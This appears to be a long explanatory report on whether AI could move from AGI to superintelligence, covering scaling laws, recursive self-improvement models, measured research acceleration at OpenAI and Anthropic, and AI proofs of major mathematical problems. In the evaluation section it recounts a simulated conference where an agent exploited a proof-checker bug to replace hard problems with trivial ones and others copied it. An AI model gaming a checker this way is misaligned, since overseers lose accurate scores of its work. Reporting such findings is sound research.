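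A system's ability grows more slowly than the computing power used to train it. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their average prediction error is called the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss fell by about 11% for each tenfold increase in computing power. Each tenfold increase removes about 11% of a smaller loss, so if computing power grows at a steady rate, the loss should fall more and more slowly.

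A small drop in the error rate can still make a large difference. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. A system that gets each step wrong 2% of the time finishes 13% of such jobs, while one with a 1% error rate finishes 37%. Genewein and colleagues therefore leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will make ability grow linearly, exponentially or at some rate in between.

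They also point out that brute force fails on almost every interesting problem. A chess engine is strong because it judges positions well enough to ignore most lines of play, and no amount of hardware would let it examine them all. More compute helps most when a system also learns which possibilities are worth examining.

### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which can run in parallel and speed one another up. One is scaling, which means training larger models on more data and letting them think for longer. Only scaling has a track record that forecasters can extrapolate. It might work even if no single model became cleverer, since billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than today's, would plausibly amount to an ASI. Success would then depend on whether developers could keep scaling for long enough.

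New paradigms are much harder to forecast. Researchers may fix the weaknesses of today's models, such as their inability to keep learning after training, by adding to the current design. A paradigm change would be more fundamental, such as replacing today's chips with ones that imitate neurons. Such a change might be necessary if models trained on human writing can't form new concepts, a possible limit known as the abstraction barrier.

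Groups of AGIs could outperform their individual members, as a company outperforms its individual employees. Fast communication would let one coordinator deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. But human groups benefit from specialization as well as from dividing up the work, and today's AI agents with specialist roles are often the same model with different instructions. Nobody knows how much near-identical copies can gain from working together.

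Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The AI can write better code, design better chips or produce better training data. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, learned from the good moves its own search found. Groups of agents can also organize themselves better and use the resources this saves to run more agents.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that some people use the term for any such feedback, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help. The first kind already exists. The stronger claim is that feedback could keep progress accelerating by itself.

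### The feedback condition

Let $r$ be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. When efficiency doubles, they can run twice as many copies, so research input arrives twice as fast. But the next doubling requires $2^{1/r}$ times as much input as the last one did. It therefore takes

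$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long. If $r$ is 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, and progress slows down.

If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient. They would take a little over three years if $r$ is 1.2, five years if it is 1, and almost 27 years if it is 0.7. With $r$ at 1.2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about four and a half years. Since that can't happen, $r$ would have to fall at some point.

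The calculation assumes that $r$ stays constant, that no step needs a human, that copies don't interfere with one another, and that research needs neither more hardware for experiments nor time to train each new model. Dropping most of these assumptions would slow the process. But the calculation counts only copies, and better software might also make each copy a better researcher.

Estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish.

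Estimates of $r$ from past data could also be too high, because some algorithms deliver most of their benefit only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a technique that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a small training run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large. Researchers with a fixed stock of hardware would never see most of that gain. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, guessing that AI companies remeasure their algorithms every few months, before scale has changed much.

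Cunningham and colleagues state the condition in a more general form, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ the speed at which it improves and $C$ the capability of AI systems, then progress accelerates by itself when

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

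The first term represents how much harder or easier research gets as algorithms improve. The product represents the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the simple model above, the first term is $1 - 1/r$ and the product is 1, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when $r$ does.

This form lets them use data from a period when people still do much of the research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their rough calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain per point has been about 9%, which is below that threshold but has been rising.

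Cunningham and colleagues also warn that an AI might get steadily better at optimizing training code, and so at improving itself, without getting much better at anything else. A system that improved rapidly in this way would not be an ASI by any of the usual definitions, and it would be of little use against disease or poverty.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text before any further training. Pachocki regards this as the key to understanding advances in AI. The loss, also called log-perplexity, was measured on OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started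 producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, a model typically gave the correct text a probability of 37% at 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the loss scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one. A steady power law like the one Kaplan and colleagues found would have implied that the decline would slow.

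In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) took the record as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau. That seems right, but the new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up.

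Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which fits gw's account. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on, and its models do not all divide text the same way. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the curve.

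Loss also fails to capture much of a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) compared models that anyone can download. Among models with equal loss, ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as they did for the best downloadable models overall.

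Prediction can also improve faster without a matching change in measured ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish article about a METR note of December 5, reports that the loss has broken from its trend but broad capability indices have not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore in prediction, and nobody has yet found one of that size in ability.

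### The pace inside Anthropic

METR also looked for acceleration at Anthropic, where METR staff had access to internal data for eleven weeks. METR's main conclusion, published on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

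Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

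People can easily overestimate how much AI helps with research. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa calculated that this would make individual researchers somewhat more than twice as productive, since code is only one part of research.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace does not show that the pace will double again, because further acceleration could still depend on hardware and people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise describes AI that designs its own successor as neither here yet nor inevitable.

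The blogger nostalgebraist offers a competing explanation for the doubling in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak to have caused the 2024 speedup, so Anthropic's may just reflect its later adoption of the same training method. Epoch AI also dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which it found in three of four measures. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

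Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. METR disclosed the redactions, described what it could, and said that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got the verdict without the evidence. Brinsa adds that in August Anthropic publicly put its speedup below a factor of 2, when its private estimate was only just below 2 and one leading indicator implied 1.97. Outsiders can check public benchmark scores for a change in trend, but they have to take the 80% attributed to AI largely on trust.

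### What could slow progress down

Genewein and colleagues expect developers to run out of high-quality training text later this decade, and models trained repeatedly on their own raw output tend to get worse. Developers can instead use computing power to produce new data, either by having a model reason at length and training the next model on its best answers, or by running simulations.

High costs and limited energy might stop spending from growing. Larger systems also use more of their time moving data between chips, which wastes some of the added hardware. Companies can respond by making algorithms more efficient and using revenue from AI to build more data centers. Governments might also slow development after an accident or a public backlash, though competition between countries gives them a reason not to.

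AI research may get harder. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers think such agents find only the easy improvements. If they are right, the first gains will come quickly but will be a poor guide to the speed of later ones. However, better agents could find harder improvements. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's investigators saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic.

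Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory gets a thousand times as many AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might have to wait to run experiments. How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. One of their models implied that researchers could readily substitute thinking for compute. The other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they could not. The study covers too few companies, and its two results differ too much, to settle the question.

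### Scoring work that no human can judge

Any process of improvement needs a way to tell which version is better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. People can grade a school essay, but they may be unable to grade a theory that no human understands, and they certainly can't grade thousands of them a day. If the scores are wrong, self-improvement will stall or produce systems that are good only at getting high scores.

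Automatic scoring is already unreliable. METR had maintainers of software projects review code from AI agents that had passed the tests in a well-known benchmark, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Benchmarks also stop being useful sooner as systems become more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

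A group of agents can also exploit the scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference in which agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned of the trick and used it on unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. The researchers believe that such objectors could have contained it if they had been given a way to impose penalties.

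AI systems can help write new tests and check one another's work. Developers could also judge a system by its real-world results, such as scientific progress, but these arrive slowly and depend partly on luck. Neither approach yet provides a fast, trustworthy measure of general ability above the human level. Rapid gains are therefore more likely in fields such as mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a result that no one would have thought of, than in fields where success is a matter of judgment.

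### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that a sustained intelligence explosion is unlikely. The hypothesis requires intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate until machines surpass people by orders of magnitude. Thorstad thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he finds the existing arguments weak. For example, he argues that Chalmers gave little support for the assumption that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence.

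Thorstad also gave four reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find, and any step that can't be accelerated eventually limits the whole process. Chip components can't shrink forever. Exponential growth in computing power has also often brought only linear improvement, as in the ratings of chess programs.

The fact that new ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis, because $r$ already accounts for it. The value of 1.2 means that the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of research. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about computer chips. Keeping chips improving at the same rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year.

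The conclusion from the chess example depends on how ability is measured. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a program that gains points steadily improves its odds exponentially. For other tasks, the right measure might be the number of patients cured or problems solved, and no general rule relates these numbers to computing power.

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because the simple model leaves them out and the data on experiments are inconclusive. Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption and that growth in finite systems usually levels off. METR lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, but it finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

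AI could improve a great deal even if growth slows from the start. If $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes six months, software becomes eight times as efficient in about two years. The next three doublings take about five more years.

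## Scientific creativity: what machines have discovered and what they have not

Scientific creativity, one of the abilities that Bostrom named, combines several kinds of work. The doctor Ignaz Semmelweis did all of them at Vienna's general hospital in the 1840s. Women in one of its maternity clinics died of childbed fever more than twice as often as women in the other, and Semmelweis wanted to know why. Medical students worked in the deadlier clinic and midwives in the safer one. Then a colleague was cut by a scalpel during an autopsy and died with symptoms much like the mothers'. Semmelweis formed the concept of "cadaverous particles" that hands could carry, and guessed that students were bringing them from the dissecting room. In May 1847 he made the students wash their hands in a chlorine solution. About 18% of the clinic's mothers had died in April, and about 2% died in June. Semmelweis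 concluded that the particles caused the disease and saw, as many of his colleagues did not, that this mattered far beyond Vienna.

A machine could be superhuman at some of these steps and ordinary at others. Reasonable standards would be:

| Step | What would count as superhuman |
|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Its questions lead to more important discoveries than the ones a whole field picks for itself |
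| Forming concepts | It regularly introduces concepts that experts adopt because they explain more than the old ones |
| Generating hypotheses | More of its hypotheses survive testing than the best experts' do, and they are at least as new |
| Designing tests | Its tests settle a question with fewer or cheaper experiments |
| Interpreting results | It draws the right conclusion from the same data more often, and notices when a result is a mistake |
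| Recognizing importance | It predicts better than experts which results others will build on |

### The mathematical record of 2026

In mathematics, a proof takes the place of an experiment, and a computer can check it. As recently as 2025, AI mostly made small improvements. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial in which mathematicians gave Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians thought an expert could have obtained any single result in a few months. The results of autumn 2026 differ because experts had tried and failed to solve those problems for decades.

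One of them concerns the minimum spanning tree, which is the cheapest network that joins a set of points, such as towns to be connected by cable. Computer scientists had a method whose running time was almost proportional to the size of the problem, and another that was exactly proportional but relied on random choices. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that needs no randomness and whose running time is exactly proportional. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own work was to verify and then simplify the argument. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this a huge open problem, one on which his wife had spent about two years. The gain is theoretical, since the factor that the new method removes is at most about four for any network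 that could exist. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on a related problem that also had AI help, cited the result the same month.

The proof that VP ≠ VNP needed even less from people. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ below, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. In larger tables, both combine the same products, but the determinant subtracts half of them while the permanent adds them all. A computer can find determinants quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that permanents are much harder, so that the number of additions and multiplications grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, $n$. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that the number is at least about

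$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

for some constant $c$. The exponent on the right keeps growing with $n$, so no fixed power is enough. OpenAI released its own proof hours later, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes about $2^n$ steps, which is far more, so the true difficulty of the permanent is still unknown.

Aaronson explains that both proofs first compress the problem and then use diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, the program mathematicians had built to attack a closely related question. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked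 proofs. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge thinks the work goes far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Many experts saw the result as a step toward solving the P versus NP problem, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* listed as open on December 3.

AI has overturned beliefs as well as confirmed them. Many researchers built on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Both companies' models refuted it this year.

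Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. If they do, the number of primes below any given size stays very close to what a simple formula predicts. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. In October an AI proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the zeros stay a fixed distance away from the edge of the region where they could be. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof, unlike other recent ones.

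On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes a plan to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting. He guided Claude to the right general setting, and then, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument repeats a certain construction, and for a sum of length $X$ Claude proposed repeating it $\sqrt{X}$ times, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. A week earlier, Metaculus forecasters had put the solution in 2035, although some of those forecasts were probably out of date.

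Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking all 175,187 files with Lean's core program and the parts that matter with a second, independently written program. Both programs accepted the proof. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude cut it to about 76,000 lines. People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still derives the central inequality from thirteen statements it does not prove. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theater in Cambridge to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

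### Eighty-eight hours on the Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI has described in some detail how its agents solved the fluid-flow problem. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ any outside force, such as a propeller. A further condition keeps the fluid from being compressed. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called a blowup. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't do this, so a blowup would show where the equations stop describing them.

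A blowup is hard to arrange because the prize rules require the force $f$ to be smooth. One could write down a flow whose speed becomes infinite and solve the equation for the force that would produce it, but that force would normally become infinite or jagged too. For it to stay smooth, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity must grow without limit and still cancel almost exactly, leaving only a smooth remainder.

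Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already developed much of the approach. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, their method layers infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the combination blows up. By 2023 it worked for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but only with a rough force. Most of the field was using computer simulations instead.

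OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the following account. On September 1, the company's researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Using a new model they had been training since August 28, they set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can blow up.

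The staff had also included some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup with no outside force. The staff, who had not expected this, moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on to the others. When a better-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.

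On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents found a solution. It is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out, spinning faster as it narrows, so that its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion tokens of output, roughly as much text as a million books.

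Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million at that price. The problem carries a $1 million prize, which OpenAI does not intend to claim.

The rumor was about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to extend the Madrid method to a smooth force, and had a checked proof for the Euler equations by August 22. They announced it twelve hours before OpenAI announced its result. OpenAI recognizes that their result for the Euler equations with an outside force came first. It says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work, but it "cannot rule out" that anonymized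 data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) presents the dispute as being about whether scientists can safely use such tools for unpublished work.

Whatever the truth about the data, Quanta Magazine reports that both efforts relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, which Terence Tao (November 2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*

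In each of these cases, people had chosen the question long ago, and everyone knew that the answer would matter. The AI found an approach and carried it out. On such problems it already meets the superhuman standard for hypotheses and tests, if a proof strategy counts as a hypothesis. The work hardly required it to choose questions or recognize importance. The closest thing to an exception is OpenAI's decision to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, but people made that decision, using the agents' results.

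### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Outside mathematics, somebody has to test a hypothesis by experiment. Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis and colleagues described in *Towards an AI Co-Scientist* (2025), is a group of agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them and compare them in pairs in a tournament. A hypothesis gains rating points when it wins a comparison, as a chess player does after winning a game, and other agents try to improve the highest-rated ones. Genewein and colleagues expect that almost anyone will eventually be able to run such a tournament for a few dollars.

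In one trial the co-scientist looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukemia. Experts picked five candidates from its proposals, and three of them suppressed leukemia cells in the laboratory. So did one of three further candidates that had no earlier evidence for this disease. A separate team at Stanford used the system to find treatments for liver fibrosis. It suggested three targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. The team's leader also chose two targets, and neither worked. The difference is encouraging but could easily be luck, and many compounds that affect cells in a dish never help a patient.

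In a better-known trial, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London tested the co-scientist on a question they had spent about a decade answering, which was how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. They had found that the DNA uses tails from different viruses. Before they published this explanation, they gave the system the question, and within two days it ranked the same explanation first. However, an earlier paper by the team had already described part of the mechanism, and the system had access to it, so the last step was smaller than a decade of work suggests. Finding such a step is still useful, because the scientists took years to see it.

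AI can also plan experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds the model designed more than 36,000 different reaction mixtures, using the results of each round to design the next, and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People chose the goal, and it was easy to measure. The experiments tested only one protein, so the recipe may not work as well for others.

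AI has been weaker at interpreting findings. Kosmos, a system that reads papers and analyzes data for hours at a time, produces reports that cite evidence for each statement. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) had experts check 102 of these statements. About 86% of the statements based on data analysis were accurate, but only 58% of those that combined findings into an interpretation were. The models behind Kosmos are now more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But a wrong interpretation can still waste a laboratory's money, because it guides what the laboratory does next.

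### Research ideas before and after the work

Laboratories test only the few hypotheses that someone thinks are worth testing, so the average quality of AI ideas matters. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared AI ideas with human ones in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one idea each and had an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in a similar style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. They judged the AI's ideas slightly less feasible.

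The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, because most of them came up with an idea for the study instead of submitting their best one. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the AI generated on a topic were distinct, so generating more soon stopped helping.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had people carry out the ideas. They assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing the source of the ideas. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. Once reviewers could see experiments, they considered whether a method worked and whether the comparisons were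 fair, which a proposal can leave vague.

Newer systems can carry out a whole research project. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by AI to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, with the organizers' consent. One scored well enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as agreed. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, however. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a harder test of stronger models, in which expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected papers that frontier agents had produced on open-ended questions in AI research. That study dates from July, and nobody has yet repeated the test with the later models that solved Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis.

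### Would a pre-Newtonian model reach relativity?

Some researchers suspect that AI models face a deeper limit than poor judgment. Science sometimes advances by introducing a new concept, as when Newton separated mass from weight. Genewein and colleagues consider an "abstraction barrier" that would confine models trained on human writing to recombining old concepts. As a thought experiment, could a model trained only on texts written before Newton ever arrive at Einstein's theory of relativity?

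Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, gives a reason to doubt it in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). Lerchner argues that nature doesn't come divided into symbols. A voltage in a chip varies continuously, and it counts as a 0 or a 1 only because someone has decided where to draw the line. More generally, a being that experiences the world, which Lerchner calls the mapmaker, has to divide it into meaningful units before a computer can process them. Lerchner uses this argument to deny that computers can be conscious. Applied to science, it implies that a language model works with concepts people have already formed. The model may find connections among them that nobody has noticed, but to form new concepts it would have to go back to the world they describe.

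Some experimental evidence supports the worry. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very well. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formula that best described them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model could predict orbits without having the concept that explains them. But it was small and trained only on data about orbits.

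Several people have tried versions of the thought experiment with old texts. In 2026 Michael Hla trained a small model on writing from before 1900 and described the results of later experiments to it. Some of its answers included the suggestion that light comes in definite quantities of energy, which Einstein proposed in 1905, but the model could not reason reliably enough to develop the idea. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, Talkie, on text from before 1931. Given a few examples of computer code, which did not exist in its training period, it could write some very simple programs. Both results are hard to interpret because later knowledge can enter old collections through modern introductions and wrong dates, and because an experimenter who knows the answer also knows which clues to provide.

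Failure would be hard to interpret too. Far less text survives from before 1900 than training a modern model requires, so a model trained on it might fail simply because it is weak. The pre-Newtonian version is also unfair. Einstein had Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and precise measurements of light, and no person who knew only medieval physics would have reached relativity by thinking alone. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a better test, which is to train a model on everything up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

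Lerchner's argument also seems to rule out new concepts from human scientists. They get most of their concepts from other people and still sometimes add one, so relying on inherited concepts can't be enough to prevent new ones. Feedback from something other than text may be what matters, and machines can get that from games, simulations and laboratories. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), extracted concepts from its network that do not appear in human play and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions. Lerchner could answer that people had defined the board and pieces, but no person had supplied these useful concepts.

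The proofs of 2026 do not settle whether the barrier exists. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis builds on an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, and the VP ≠ VNP proofs end with a nineteenth-century technique. Both results could be brilliant recombinations of existing ideas. But much of human mathematics also looks like this, and historians often identify a new concept only after others have used it for years. It would be good evidence against the barrier if mathematicians found an idea in the proofs that needed a new word.

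### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor and colleagues instead see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks, whose results are easy to check reliably, and what it can do on open-ended ones. This is another instance of the evaluation problem. A proof checker can score millions of attempts a day during training, but no program can determine whether a research question was worth asking.

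The mathematical results fit the half of this claim about verifiable problems very well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Much of applied science is testable in this sense. Engineers can measure a battery's capacity and chemists can measure a reaction's yield, though both take longer than checking a proof in Lean.

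The proofs also make the distinction less clear. Lean can check a finished argument and any lemma along the way, but it can't assess whether an unfinished argument is promising. The agents had to judge which approaches deserved more effort, which mathematicians usually consider a matter of taste. Some of that judgment may have come from trying thousands of approaches at once, and staff supplied some more in the Navier–Stokes case. Even so, a system can apparently learn a good deal of open-ended judgment when the final result can be reliably checked.

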